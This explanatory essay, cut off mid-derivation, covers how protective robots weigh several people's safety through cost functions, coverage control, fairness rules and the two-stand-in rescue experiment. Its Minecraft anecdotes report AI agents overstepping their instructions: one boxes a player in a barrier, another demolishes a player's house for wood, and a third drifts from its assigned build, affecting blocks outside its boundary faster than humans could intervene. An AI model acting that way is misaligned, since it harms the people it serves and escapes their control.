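# How a duty to protect everyone equally distorts where a robot goes, and how to set and check a better rule

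## What it means for a robot to protect many people equally

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body with a position, such as a robot or a character in a game world. Some embodied agents have a protective duty, which is an instruction to prevent harm to people as well as avoid causing it. A security robot in a shopping centre has a weak protective duty, and a rescue robot has a strong one. When the duty covers several people, designers must decide how the software compares one person's safety with another's. Most would start by treating everyone equally, but "equally" has at least four meanings. Because the robot has only one body, where it goes can depend on which meaning the designers choose.

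In Minecraft, a building and survival game, monsters attack the players. In 2024 a user of the social network X called repligate described adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, to a shared game. Micael copied the post to a discussion forum in *AI trying to play Minecraft*. When the players asked the model to protect them all, its character began teleporting from one player to another every few seconds, scanning each player's surroundings and killing any threat it found. Repligate found this disconcerting but very effective, and reported that monsters never got as far as threatening repligate. Then someone told the model to protect repligate in particular. The model wrote a routine that did the same scanning but also built a barrier of blocks around repligate and moved it whenever repligate ran. Repligate at first mistook this for an attack.

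This is one person's anecdote about a two-year-old model. The post doesn't include the exact wording of the instruction or a count of attacks with and without the model's help. The software also gave the model powers that no robot has. The model played through Mindcraft, a project that Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion* describes as a way for language models to play by text command. Such commands can be both powerful and indiscriminate. *AI #87*, by thezvi, relays another case in which Sonnet tore down a player's house to get wood for a treehouse, because the command for collecting jungle logs did not distinguish trees from walls.

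A robot's reach is the distance within which it can arrive in time to prevent a harm. Teleportation matters most here because it gives a character unlimited reach. The K5, a wheeled patrol robot, typically travels at about one mile an hour, or 0.45 metres a second, according to its maker, Knightscope (2016). If it changed its target about every five seconds, as the Minecraft character did, it would travel a little over two metres between changes.

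### From instruction to movement

A conventional robot cannot act directly on the instruction "keep these people safe". Engineers translate it into a cycle of sensing, predicting, scoring and moving that the software repeats, often many times a second.

The software uses measurements from cameras, laser rangefinders and sonar to list the people nearby, with an estimated position and speed for each. The K5 of 2016 carried nearly 30 sensors, which Knightscope said could detect objects from less than an inch to more than 300 feet away. Anyone the sensors miss is not on the list, so the rules cannot take that person into account, whatever weight they would have given them.

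Next the software estimates where everyone on the list will be over the following seconds. The simplest method assumes that people keep their present speed and direction, so someone six metres away walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second should reach it in four seconds. This assumption often fails for small children. More elaborate methods learn from recordings of how people walk, or allow for how people react to the robot.

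The choice between actions falls to a cost function, the formula that scores each possible position or action, of which the robot takes the lowest-scoring. For a protective duty towards *n* people, a simple version is:

*J(a) = w₁r₁(a) + w₂r₂(a) + … + wₙrₙ(a) + c(a)*

Here *a* is a candidate action, and *r₁(a)* is the risk that the first person still faces if the robot takes it. The weight *w₁* sets how much that risk counts. The last term, *c(a)*, covers everything else the designers care about, such as battery use and the chance that the robot bumps into someone. An equal-weight rule gives each person's safety or discomfort the same weight and adds up the results, so it sets all the *w*s to the same number. The rule doesn't specify what *r* measures. One designer may use the chance of injury and another the distance between robot and person, so the same equal weights can produce different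 behaviour.

Finally, the motors carry out the first part of the chosen action, the sensors take new readings and the cycle starts again. Because the software recomputes every score in each cycle, the best action can change, and the robot may then head for a different person. The two-person rescue experiment, covered in the discussion of switching, shows the harm this can cause.

A language model playing Minecraft usually has no such formula written out. It plans in words or code, acts, looks at the result and plans again. The barrier around repligate is an example. The routine tracked the player's position and nearby threats, but nothing in the account suggests that it assigned any value to the player's freedom to walk about. The formula above would need a separate term for that freedom, because a cost function without one scores a person in a sealed box as perfectly protected.

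An agent can also drift from its original instruction as the loop runs. In *Detecting AI agent failure modes in simulations*, Andrzejewski tested this in the same game with a task that involved no protection. The agent was told to fill an area of 100 by 100 blocks, 320 high, with diamond blocks and to leave everything outside it alone. Around the fourteenth action it started placing diamond ore, by the twenty-second it was placing gold ore, and over the next twenty it moved towards building a castle out of valuable materials. All five early attempts failed. Andrzejewski then added a second model, with no memory of the run, to check the agent's actions periodically and restate the goal, and all five later attempts succeeded. He also found that commands addressed to every entity in the game sometimes took effect outside the boundary, and that the agent acted too fast for human players to step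 in. Five attempts under each condition is a small sample, and placing diamond blocks is a much simpler task than keeping a person safe. Still, the result is a reason to check what an agent is pursuing late in a shift as well as at the start.

### Four meanings of "equal"

Equal moral worth is the claim that an injury to one person matters as much, in itself, as the same injury to another. Giving each person the same weight *w* in the cost function is an engineering choice. A designer could instead aim for equal attention time, so that the robot spends the same time with each person, or equal resulting safety, so that everyone faces the same risk once the robot has done what it can.

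An example with two people is enough to show how these differ. Suppose Ana and Ben work at opposite ends of a yard. Ana faces one dangerous event a day on average, such as a driver reversing without looking. Ben, who works beside the loading gate, faces four. The robot stops every event that threatens the person it is with and none that threatens the other. It takes a minute to cross the yard, which is too slow to respond to an alarm at the far end but short enough to ignore in a day's totals.

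Let *s* be the share of the day the robot spends with Ana. She then suffers 1 − *s* harms a day, Ben suffers 4*s*, and the total is 1 + 3*s*.

| What the designer makes equal | Share of the day with Ana | Harms to Ana per day | Harms to Ben per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the sum | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Attention time | 1/2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Resulting safety | 1/5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

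The equal-weight rule minimizes the total by setting *s* to zero, so the robot never visits Ana. She is then the only one who gets hurt, although she started the day safer than Ben. The formula gives her safety the same weight as his, but an hour beside Ben prevents four times as many harms as an hour beside her.

Splitting the day evenly between Ana and Ben produces the most harm, and four fifths of that harm falls on Ben. To make them equally safe, the robot has to spend four hours at Ben's end for every hour at Ana's, which results in 0.6 more harms a day than the minimum.

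Equal moral worth has no row in the table because it does not favor any one row. Someone who believes that Ana and Ben matter equally could defend the first row because it prevents the most harm, whoever would have suffered it. The same person could defend the second because both have the same claim on a shared service, or the third because neither should carry more of the danger than the other. A utilitarian who objects that equal worth does lead to equal weights in a sum is also assuming that harms to different people can be added together and traded off, which the other two positions reject or limit. To use the moral claim, a robot therefore also needs a priority rule, which states whom it protects first when it cannot protect everyone.

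The equal-weight rule also fails to determine where the robot should go if Ben's end of the yard becomes as quiet as Ana's. The total is then (1 − *s*) + *s*, which equals 1 whatever the robot does, so the rule scores guarding Ana all day, guarding Ben all day and any mixture of the two the same. Some incidental feature of the program will decide between them. For instance, a small penalty for battery use in *c(a)* would keep the robot beside whichever person it was with first, leaving the other unprotected to save a little electricity.

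The Minecraft account could not show the differences between these four meanings. The character arrived instantly and returned to each player every few seconds, apparently sooner than a monster could do serious damage, so time spent with one player took almost nothing away from the others. The meanings differ in practice once travel takes time and the robot's reach is shorter than the distance between the people it guards.

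### What robots near people do today

Few working robots face the problem of Ana and Ben, because few physically protect anyone. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, registered sales of more than 199,000 professional service robots in 2024. IFR's *Executive Summary WR 2025 Service Robots* (2025) ranks the combined class of search and rescue and security robots fifth by units sold, after transport, hospitality, cleaning and agriculture. Transport robots made up 102,900 of the total, according to IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom*, and the most important group among them moves goods indoors, away from public traffic. Hospitality robots, which carry dishes or guide visitors, made up just over 42,000.

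Security robots mostly patrol, watch and pass on what they record. Knightscope describes its own as robots that "deter, detect and report". People do the rest of the work. When Knightscope (2026) announced its purchase of the firm Event Risk, it listed four parts of its service: the machines, the software, live monitoring and licensed security agents. Knightscope now reports 434 clients and more than 4.4 million hours of autonomous operation.

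The robot dogs at the 2026 football World Cup worked in much the same way. Guadalupe, the municipality in greater Monterrey that contains one of the stadiums, bought four for about 2.5 million pesos (roughly $145,000). Mexico News Daily's *Robot dog pack will guard fans at Monterrey’s World Cup stadium* (2026) explains that they carry cameras, night-vision lenses and loudspeakers but no weapons, and that each needs a human operator. AFP's *Robot dogs to help Mexican police at 2026 World Cup* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one robot met an armed man in an abandoned building and ordered him through its loudspeaker to drop his gun, while police officers followed behind and watched the video. During the tournament, Cruz Paez (2026) reported in *Mexico deploys robot security dogs at FIFA World Cup* that the police were sending robots into car parks and crowded areas before officers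 went in.

This scheme protects the police first, although headlines described it as guarding fans. The mayor, Héctor García, said that the idea arose after two officers died on patrol in 2025, and he openly gave the officers' physical safety as the robots' purpose. Spectators benefit indirectly, if the police respond better for having seen the video. This priority needs no weights in a cost function, because a human operator decides where each robot goes. Other machines at the tournament may have decided more for themselves. OECD's *AI Robotic Dogs Deployed for Security at 2026 FIFA World Cup*, a machine-written entry in the organisation's register of AI incidents, reports that robot dogs at stadiums in the United States and Mexico would operate autonomously or by remote control. It records privacy concerns but no actual harm.

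Manufacturers are preparing robots for more forceful work. The Asia Business Daily's *Robocop T800 Patrols Chinese Streets* lists security and patrol among the fields humanoid robots are entering in China. In October 2026, the Chinese company Unitree presented the H2-X, a humanoid meant for security and emergency rescue, with a video of it kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. The next day, the robot lost part of a leg in a failed side flip at a demonstration, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026).

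### Accidents with bystanders

Robots in public places have already hurt people. On July 7, 2016, a Knightscope K5 security robot weighing about 300 pounds collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. The boy's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down, kept going and ran over his right foot (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). According to Knightscope's incident report, the robot veered left to avoid the boy, but he ran backwards into it, at which point the robot stopped and he fell. The company also said that the sensors had registered no vibration and that the motors, which would fault on meeting an obstacle, had not done so.

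Those readings fit the company's account that the wheels never touched the foot, but they also fit the mother's account if the robot drove over her child without detecting it. Both sides agree that the injury was minor, and the shopping centre took its robots out of service while it investigated, according to Gizmodo's *Shopping Centre Suspends Security Robot After It Clobbered A Toddler* (2016).

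A video that spread in early June 2026 shows a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot weighing roughly 70 pounds, landing a spinning kick in a small boy's stomach during a show in Xinjiang, in north-western China. The boy had leaned in close while the robot was performing its routine. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) notes that he was not seriously injured. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* quotes a Shanghai Daily report that his mother complained the staff were slow to react. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) explains that operators program the moves for such shows in advance and that these humanoids are still poor at noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them.

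Two other entries in the OECD's register describe similar incidents. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) reports that a humanoid dancing in a shopping mall failed to detect a child and hit the child in the face with its arm. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* reports a collision that injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu.

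These accidents show robots failing to avoid harm, but they are not evidence about equal weighting. The performing robots had no protective duty. The K5 had one only in the loose sense that it patrolled for the public's safety, and neither account of the collision describes it choosing between the boy and somebody else. As far as the reports show, the failures were in sensing, in predicting a child's movements, or in a fixed routine that did not adjust to the audience. Different weights would not have helped in any of them. A fair test of the equal-weight rule needs a robot that is trying to protect at least two people and cannot reach both in time.

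## Where an equal-weight rule makes the robot stand

A simple version of that test has one robot and ten people on a straight path. Nine people stand together at 0 m and one stands at 20 m. The robot waits somewhere on the path until something threatens one of them, then has five seconds to reach that person. It moves at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, so it can cover 7.5 m in that time. No position on the path is within 7.5 m of everyone.

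Designers could use any of four costs to decide where it waits. With *d* for the distance between the robot and a person, they are:

- the sum of squared distances, which adds up *d²* over all ten people;
- the sum of distances, which adds up *d*;
- the largest distance, which is the *d* of whoever stands furthest from the robot;
- the number of people outside reach, which adds one for everyone whose *d* is more than 7.5 m.

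The two sums and the head count are equal-weight rules. They differ only in how they define each person's risk, *r* in the general formula. Minimizing the largest distance is a minimax rule, which makes the worst-served person's result as good as possible.

### Predicting the position

We can find where a cost function sends the robot by checking how the score changes when the robot takes a small step along the path. The robot settles where no such step lowers the score.

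With the robot at *x* metres, the sum of squared distances is 9*x*² + (20 − *x*)². Its slope, 18*x* − 2(20 − *x*), is zero at *x* = 2, where the sum is smallest. Minimising this sum always puts the robot at the average of the people's positions, here 2 m. From there, the robot can reach any of the nine in under two seconds but needs twelve to reach the person at the far end.

The sum of distances is 9*x* + (20 − *x*), or 20 + 8*x*. Every metre towards the lone person takes the robot a metre further from nine people and a metre closer to one, so it stays at 0 m. It would stay there even if the lone person stood 200 m away, because only the number of people on each side determines where the sum is smallest.

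The largest distance depends only on the furthest person. It shrinks from 20 m as the robot leaves the nine, then grows once the robot passes halfway, because the nine are now the furthest away. The score is therefore lowest at 10 m, whether there are nine people at 0 m or ninety. From there the robot needs 6.7 seconds to reach anyone and would arrive too late for everyone.

One person is out of reach if the robot stands within 7.5 m of the nine, and nine are out of reach if it stands within 7.5 m of the lone person. All ten are out of reach if it stands between 7.5 m and 12.5 m from the nine. Every position within reach of the nine scores equally well, so the designer can choose among them on other grounds, such as keeping a doorway clear.

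On open ground the same reasoning works in two dimensions. Minimising the sum of squared distances still puts the robot at the average position, and minimising the largest distance puts it at the centre of the smallest circle that encloses everyone. The head count puts it at the centre of whichever circle of radius 7.5 m contains the most people.

Planners have used these measures since the 1960s to decide where to put depots, shops and emergency services. Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) review the standard models in *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*. The p-median model minimizes the average distance, which gives the same position as minimizing the sum. The p-center model minimizes the largest distance, and the maximal covering model serves as many people as possible within a set distance. Horton and colleagues warn that the p-median model can leave some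 residents many miles from a service, while the p-center model does not account for most people's experience. In the ten-person example, the p-center model does even worse, leaving all ten people unprotected.

### Five people at each end

If four of the nine walk to the far end, each end has five people. The sum of squared distances is 1,000 with the robot at 10 m and 2,000 with the robot beside either group. Under the formula, the midpoint is twice as good, although the robot can reach nobody from there and could reach five people from either end.

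This can happen without an exactly even split. With *k* of the ten people at the far end, the average position is 2*k* metres. When three people are there, the robot stands at 6 m and can reach the other seven. If one of those seven walks down the path to join them, the robot moves to 8 m and can reach no one.

The sum of distances is 5*x* + 5(20 − *x*), which equals 100 at every point between the groups. This is the same kind of tie as the one between Ana and Ben when both ends of the yard are equally quiet, and here sensor noise can break it. If the sensors briefly lose one person, the software counts five against four, and the lowest score moves to the larger group's end. If nothing breaks the tie, the robot stays where it is, which may be in the quarter of the path, from 7.5 m to 12.5 m, that is out of reach of both groups.

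| Cost | Position with nine and one | People within reach | Position with five and five | People within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared distances | 2 m | 9 | 10 m | 0 |
| Sum of distances | 0 m | 9 | Anywhere from 0 to 20 m | 5 or 0 |
| Largest distance | 10 m | 0 | 10 m | 0 |
| People outside reach | Within 7.5 m of the nine | 9 | Within 7.5 m of either group | 5 |

### Coverage control

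Engineers use a method called coverage control to decide where to place teams of robots. Most of it goes back to *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks* (Cortés, Martínez and colleagues, 2002; journal version 2004). The paper's robots are mobile sensors, such as a team with microphones trying to locate a sound. A microphone picks up a sound slightly less well with each extra metre, so a penalty that grows smoothly with distance suits it. But a robot that has to arrive within five seconds has a sharp cutoff, so it is fully useful at 7.4 m and no use at 7.6 m.

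The method minimizes a locational cost:

*H = Σᵢ ∫ f(‖q − pᵢ‖) φ(q) dq*

Here *pᵢ* is the position of robot *i*, and *q* runs over every point in the region assigned to that robot. The density *φ(q)* describes how important a point is, or how likely an event is to happen there. The function *f* turns distance into a penalty and is usually the square. To place a team, the software repeats three steps:

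1. It assigns every point to the nearest robot. The result is called a Voronoi partition.
2. It finds the centre of each robot's region, counting points with a higher density more heavily.
3. It moves each robot towards the centre of its own region and starts again.

Assigning points to robots and moving each robot towards the centre of its region can't raise the total penalty. Each point is assigned to its nearest robot, which gives it the smallest penalty available. For squared distance, a region's penalty is a fixed amount plus the product of the region's total density and the squared distance from the robot to the centre, so any step towards the centre lowers it. The total falls until every robot stands at the centre of its own region.

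A robot working alone has the whole area as its region, and its centre is the average position of the people. Coverage control therefore sends the robot to 2 m in the nine-and-one case and to 10 m in the five-and-five case.

*Adaptive Algorithms for Coverage Control and Space Partitioning in Mobile Robotic Networks* (2010) points out that the penalty can be the time a robot takes to reach an event instead of the distance. At a constant speed, this only divides every distance by the same number, so the best position stays the same. Speed limits have a similarly small effect. When *Two-Layer Voronoi Coverage Control for Hybrid Aerial-Ground Robot Teams in Emergency Response* (2025) tried them on four simulated agents, the agents took longer to arrive but ended up in the same set of positions. This is good for a sensor team, but a protecting robot most needs to reach people in time, and the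 formula doesn't account for whether it is fast enough. A robot at the midpoint of the path reaches all ten people in time if it moves at 2 metres a second, and none of them at 1.9.

Capping the penalty is a better repair. Cortés, Martínez and Bullo (2004) adapted the method to robots with a limited sensing or communication radius in *Spatially-Distributed Coverage Optimization and Control with Limited-Range Interactions*. Later versions replace *d²* with the smaller of *d²* and *r²*, where *r* is a range limit. If the designer sets *r* to the robot's reach of 7.5 m, anyone further away adds 56.25 to the score, whether they are 8 m away or 80 m. In the five-and-five case, the total is 281.25 beside either group and 562.5 at the midpoint, so the robot should join one group. In the nine-and-one case, it should stand with the nine.

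The repaired score can still fail if the software searches for its minimum only by small steps. Between 7.5 m and 12.5 m the capped score is the same everywhere, so a robot that starts there stays put because no small step improves its score. Software for a single robot can avoid this by scoring positions along the whole path. For teams, *Range Limited Coverage Control using Air-Ground Multi-Robot Teams* (Rudolph, Wilson and Egerstedt, 2023) used flying robots with a coarse view of the whole area to send ground robots with a short sensing range to regions that had too few.

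### When more robots help

Two robots can solve the example, one at each end. In general, a team removes the placement problem if it has enough robots to put one within reach of every person. Finding the smallest such number is the set covering problem. Even with enough robots, coverage control may not put them in the right places.

Suppose two robots start at −3 m and −1 m, just beyond the nine people at 0 m. All ten people are nearer to the robot at −1 m, so it moves to their average position at 2 m. The other robot has nobody in its region and stays where it is. After the move, the boundary between the two regions is at −0.5 m, so all ten people are still in the same region and neither robot moves again. One robot is idle and the other is 18 m from the lone person, although the team could have protected everyone.

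Cortés and colleagues acknowledged that their method can fall into this kind of trap and miss the best arrangement. When the density has two peaks, it can settle with the wrong number of robots at each. *Guaranteed sensor coverage with the weighted-D² sampling* (2014) adds that the result depends on where the robots start, with no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible. *Multi-Robot Multitask Gaussian Process Estimation and Coverage* (2026) still counts any arrangement with every robot at the centre of its region as an efficient solution, while noting that it may not be the best one.

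The rule for sharing out robots can also leave people unprotected. Rudolph and colleagues allocate ground robots to regions in proportion to the density each region contains. The lone person makes up a tenth of the total, so with a team of two, that person's end of the path is allotted a fifth of a robot. The share would reach a whole robot only with a team of ten. To stop robots from oscillating between regions, the software also ignores any surplus smaller than one robot. If both robots were beside the nine people, the surplus there would be a fifth of a robot, so the software would leave both in place.

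Even a well-placed robot can deal with only one emergency at a time. *Adaptive Algorithms for Coverage Control* assumes that the robot has time to finish with one event before the next begins, which an attack on a crowd might not allow. People also move, which changes the density. In *Distributed Time-Varying Coverage Control via Singular Perturbations*, Bao, Cortés and Martínez (2025) address this with a method in which robots exchange information much faster than they move, so that the team can follow the best arrangement as it shifts. They tested the method in simulation. Coverage control has also run on physical robots. In *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*, Pickem, Wang and colleagues (2016) used it to spread 13 miniature robots over a density in the shape of the letter R, in an arena with no people to protect.

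### People as obstacles

Coverage research has only recently begun to include people, mainly to keep robots from hitting them. *HMPCC* (Catellani, Gabbi and Sabattini, 2025) describes a controller that predicts where each person will walk over the next ten time steps. It plans the robot's route so that the chance of coming within a safety distance of anyone stays below 10%, a limit that is relaxed for later steps in the plan. The robots choose where to go using a separate map of areas of interest.

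Catellani and colleagues simulated six robots sharing a space with three, six or nine people, with ten runs for each group size. A run failed if any robot hit a person or an obstacle, or left the area. The new controller succeeded in 100%, 100% and 80% of runs, respectively, while an older method that made no predictions succeeded in 60%, 20% and 40%. At the end of the runs, the robots covered less of the important area with nine people than with three. Catellani and colleagues note that some robots may have moved away temporarily to avoid collisions.

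In this controller, people affect the robots only as obstacles. A crowd in danger would attract no robots unless someone also marked it on the map. Marking it would draw the robots towards the same people they have to keep away from, so the designer would need to specify how close the robots should get.

### Minimizing the largest cost

Fair coverage is a version of coverage control that replaces the overall sum with a minimax rule for groups. In *Constrained Learning for Decentralized Multi-Objective Coverage Control*, Cerviño, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give the example of a flood, where a single map of importance might draw all the robots to the city centre and leave the outskirts unwatched. They give each group or concern its own map, measure how poorly the robots cover each one, and make the largest of those measures as small as possible.

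To minimize the largest cost across the maps, the software gives each map a weight and runs ordinary coverage control on their weighted sum. At regular intervals, it raises the weights of the maps with the highest costs, and the robots move accordingly.

Suppose the ten-person example has two groups, the nine people and the lone person, and the robot minimizes the larger group cost. If each group's cost is its total squared distance, the two costs are equal when 9*x*² = (20 − *x*)², which puts the robot 5 m from the nine, where it protects all nine. An ordinary sum of squares would give the same position if the lone person had three times the weight of each of the others. If each group's cost is its average squared distance, the robot goes to 10 m, where it protects nobody, and the lone person in effect has nine times the weight. Malencia (2023), in *Fairness in Multi Robot Systems*, treats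 the choice of whose outcomes to compare, individuals' or whole populations', as a core part of fairness. This example shows that how outcomes are combined within a population matters too.

Cerviño and colleagues tested fair coverage in 100 simulated environments, each a 1,024 m square with four maps. Their robots used a neural network to decide how to move and what to tell their neighbours. The researchers compared this with a centralized form of the standard method, which pooled what all the robots had seen. With 32 robots, the neural network had the lower maximum cost in 94 of the 100 environments, and its average was 1.386 against 2.251. With eight robots, it had the lower maximum cost in only 68, and its average was 3% lower. The advantage was smallest when robots were scarce, which is when a rule for sharing them matters most. These figures compare two ways of steering robots and don't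 measure how much the better-served groups gave up for the worst-served one.

The same team also tried constrained coverage, which limits how poorly the robots may cover each map and so comes closer to guaranteeing a level of service. At the strictest setting they tried, the robots failed to meet 45% of these limits. Writing a minimum level of protection into the software does not ensure that the available robots can achieve it.

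### Levelling down

A rule levels down if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off in order to make everyone more equal. Philosophers raise this as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, and the same problem arises when deciding where to put a facility. Ogryczak (2000), in *Inequality measures and equitable approaches to location problems*, shows how this can happen with relative measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, which compare the differences between people's distances from the facility with the average distance. Measured inequality falls as the facility moves away from everybody, because the differences become small relative to the average, so a facility at an infinite distance would count as perfectly equal even though nobody could use it.

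In the nine-and-one case, the Gini coefficient of the distances is 0.9 when the robot stands with the nine. If it walks a kilometre directly away from the lone person, the coefficient drops to about 0.002, although the robot is further from all ten people.

Minimax is more sensible than this, because a longer distance for everyone never counts as an improvement. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) describes the largest distance as one of the simplest measures of equity. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) calls minimax the Rawlsian approach, after the philosopher John Rawls, whose argument for favouring the worst-off bears on the choice of a priority rule. Moving the robot from 0 m to 10 m halves the lone person's distance, so a defender of minimax could say it is not levelling down. But the robot still can't reach the lone person in time, and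 it can no longer reach the other nine in time either.

One reply is to apply minimax to protection instead of distance. With the reach limit in place, someone is out of reach wherever the robot stands, so minimax neither favors nor rules out the move to 10 m. A lexicographic rule breaks this tie by comparing the worst-served person first, then the second worst-served, and so on. It keeps the robot with the nine, because only one person is out of reach there. If the software compares distances, the lexicographic rule still sends the robot to 10 m, because only that position minimizes the largest distance and there is no tie to break.

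Ogryczak proposes conditions that rule out levelling down more generally. Swapping two people's results should make no difference, and an outcome that is better for someone and worse for nobody should rank higher. The second condition excludes the midpoint if the results measure reach, but allows it if they measure distance, because the lone person is closer to the robot there.

Another reply is to set a minimum level of service. The designer might require the robot to keep at least nine people within reach and, subject to that, to minimize its distance from the farthest person. The robot then stands at 7.5 m, where it can just reach the nine in time and is 12.5 m from the lone person. In practice it would need to stand somewhat closer to the nine, because any delay in reacting would put them out of reach. Requiring everyone to be within reach would be fairer, but one robot can't do that,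 so the software would also need instructions for when the requirement can't be met.

Mixing the average distance with the largest distance works less well. Horton and colleagues describe a model called the p-centdian, which scores a position by giving weight *γ* to the largest distance and the remaining weight to the average. In the nine-and-one case, the robot stays at 0 m while *γ* is below 4/9 and goes to 10 m once it is above that. A designer who raised *γ* gradually to find a position in between would see no change at first, and then the robot would move to where it could protect no one. Horton and colleagues favour a measure that uses the whole spread of distances. In their tests on American cities, it made access to services significantly better for the worst-off residents while keeping the average distance close to its best possible value. Their main case was supermarkets, where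 any shorter trip is a benefit, whereas being closer to a protecting robot helps only if the robot might now arrive in time.

Standing at the midpoint might sometimes help the lone person, because real threats don't all give five seconds' warning. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten seconds. A robot at 0 m can always help the nine and can never help the lone person, who is more than 13 seconds away. At 10 m it needs 6.7 seconds to reach anyone, so each of the ten has a one-in-three chance of rescue. The lone person now gains something real, so the levelling-down objection no longer applies. The nine suffer a large loss, from certain rescue to one chance in three, and whether to accept that loss is a moral question about priority. Designers therefore need to know how much warning to expect before they can tell whether a minimax position is a fair compromise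 or a waste.

### Equal weights or distance

A designer can find the cause of a bad position by changing the weights and the measure of risk one at a time. In the five-and-five case, minimizing squared distance with equal weights sends the robot to 10 m. If the designer keeps the weights equal but minimizes the number of people out of reach instead, the robot joins one of the groups and protects five people. The bad position therefore came from using distance as a stand-in for preventable harm.

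Changing the weights can hide this fault. If each person at the far end had a weight of 0.6 or less, minimizing squared distance would bring the robot within reach of the five people at 0 m. But the designer would have declared some people's safety less important to get a result that a better measure gives with equal weights. Minimizing the largest distance doesn't use weights, so equal weights don't cause the robot's position under that rule either.

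Equal weights leave the person standing alone without protection, just as they did Ana. Counting people outside the robot's reach doesn't help, because nine people outweigh one under any rule that adds them up equally. The lone person would need a weight of more than nine to get any protection, unless the robot divides its time between the two ends.

When the robot must protect two groups of five people, equal weights make standing near either group score the same. Scoring positions by the sum of distances also brings into the tie the stretch in the middle, where the robot can protect nobody. Counting the people out of reach instead removes that stretch from the tie, but the designer still has to decide which five people the robot will leave.

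## How switching between people can leave all of them unprotected

If a robot scores going to either of two people equally and recomputes its scores several times a second, it may break the tie differently each time and turn round before reaching either. Changing targets so often that the robot reaches none of them in time is called dithering. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) compares it to thrashing, a fault in early computers. Two programs that each needed most of the memory took turns so quickly that the machine spent most of its time loading them from disk, and neither got its work done.

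### The two-person rescue experiment

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, recorded dithering in real robots. They gave a protective duty to an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena measuring 220 by 180 cm. The danger was a virtual hole, a 60 cm square that only the rescuing robot's software had information about. A second e-puck, standing in for a person, drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles. The rescuer could save it by getting in its way, so that it turned aside to avoid a collision.

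The rescuer chose its moves with a consequence engine, a simulator that runs alongside a robot's ordinary controller and estimates what each possible action would do to everyone nearby. Every half second, the engine went through the same steps:

1. It took the current position and heading of each robot from a tracking system.
2. It simulated about 30 possible moves, each for ten seconds ahead, on the assumption that the other robots would continue in a straight line at the same speed.
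3. It scored how dangerous each outcome was for the rescuer and for the stand-in.
4. It applied an if-then rule to the scores and passed the result to the controller.

The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or thirty futures of ten seconds each. In ten real seconds, the rescuer could travel at most 1 m and a stand-in at most 0.7 m, so the rescuer was only modestly faster.

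Danger scores ran from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal, with 4 for a low-speed collision. Winfield and colleagues illustrate them with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole:

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the if-then rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the person least unsafe. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a minor collision to keep the person out of the hole.

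The real robots had 30 moves to compare, so they needed a formula to score them. One term favoured moves towards the rescuer's own goal. A second, stronger term favoured moves towards the robot at risk, but applied only when the simulation predicted danger. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe the engine's scoring as a weighted sum, which makes it similar to the cost functions discussed earlier.

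Winfield and colleagues first ran the rescuer alone, with the hole on the direct route to its goal. It avoided the hole every time. When they added one stand-in, the rescuer saved it in every run. They then added a second stand-in. Both stand-ins started the same distance from the hole and headed for it. In 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so 22 of the 66 stand-ins escaped the hole.

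In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) wrote that there was clearly time to save one of the two stand-ins. If so, a rescuer that picked either one and kept going should have saved at least 33 stand-ins. The videos showed that the failed runs went wrong because the rescuer set off towards one stand-in, the engine almost immediately detected the danger to the other, and the rescuer turned. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine ran continuously, so it could change the decision every half second.

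With 33 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of total failure is about 27% to 59%. All the runs used one arrangement of one kind of robot, so even a precise rate would be weak evidence about other machines. The cause matters more than the rate, because the engine's lack of memory between cycles helped in one trial and did damage in the next. With a single stand-in, it corrected the engine's errors, since each new simulation began from where the stand-in actually was. The next trial had two stand-ins, and without memory the rescuer had no reason to stick with its earlier choice.

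Winfield and colleagues attribute the partial successes to noise. The robots never started in exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in first, and the rescuer was well on its way before the engine detected danger to the other. In the three runs where both survived, the first rescue was quick enough to leave time for the second.

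Winfield and colleagues could easily have added a rule for breaking ties, but they left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. Winfield adds in his post that they also wanted to test the robot with a balanced dilemma. The ethical concern applies to choosing which person to save, but on almost any moral view, saving one of two people is better than saving neither. An engineer could therefore have made the robot keep to its first choice, however arbitrary, without claiming that either stand-in mattered more.

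### How quickly the time runs out

Suppose a threat to Ana and Ben begins at the same moment. Each is four seconds' travel from the robot, in opposite directions, and it must reach either of them within six seconds. Each second spent heading away from the person it finally reaches puts the robot a second further off, and it needs another second to make up the lost ground. If *w* is the total time spent heading away from that person, the robot arrives after

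*T = 4 + 2w*

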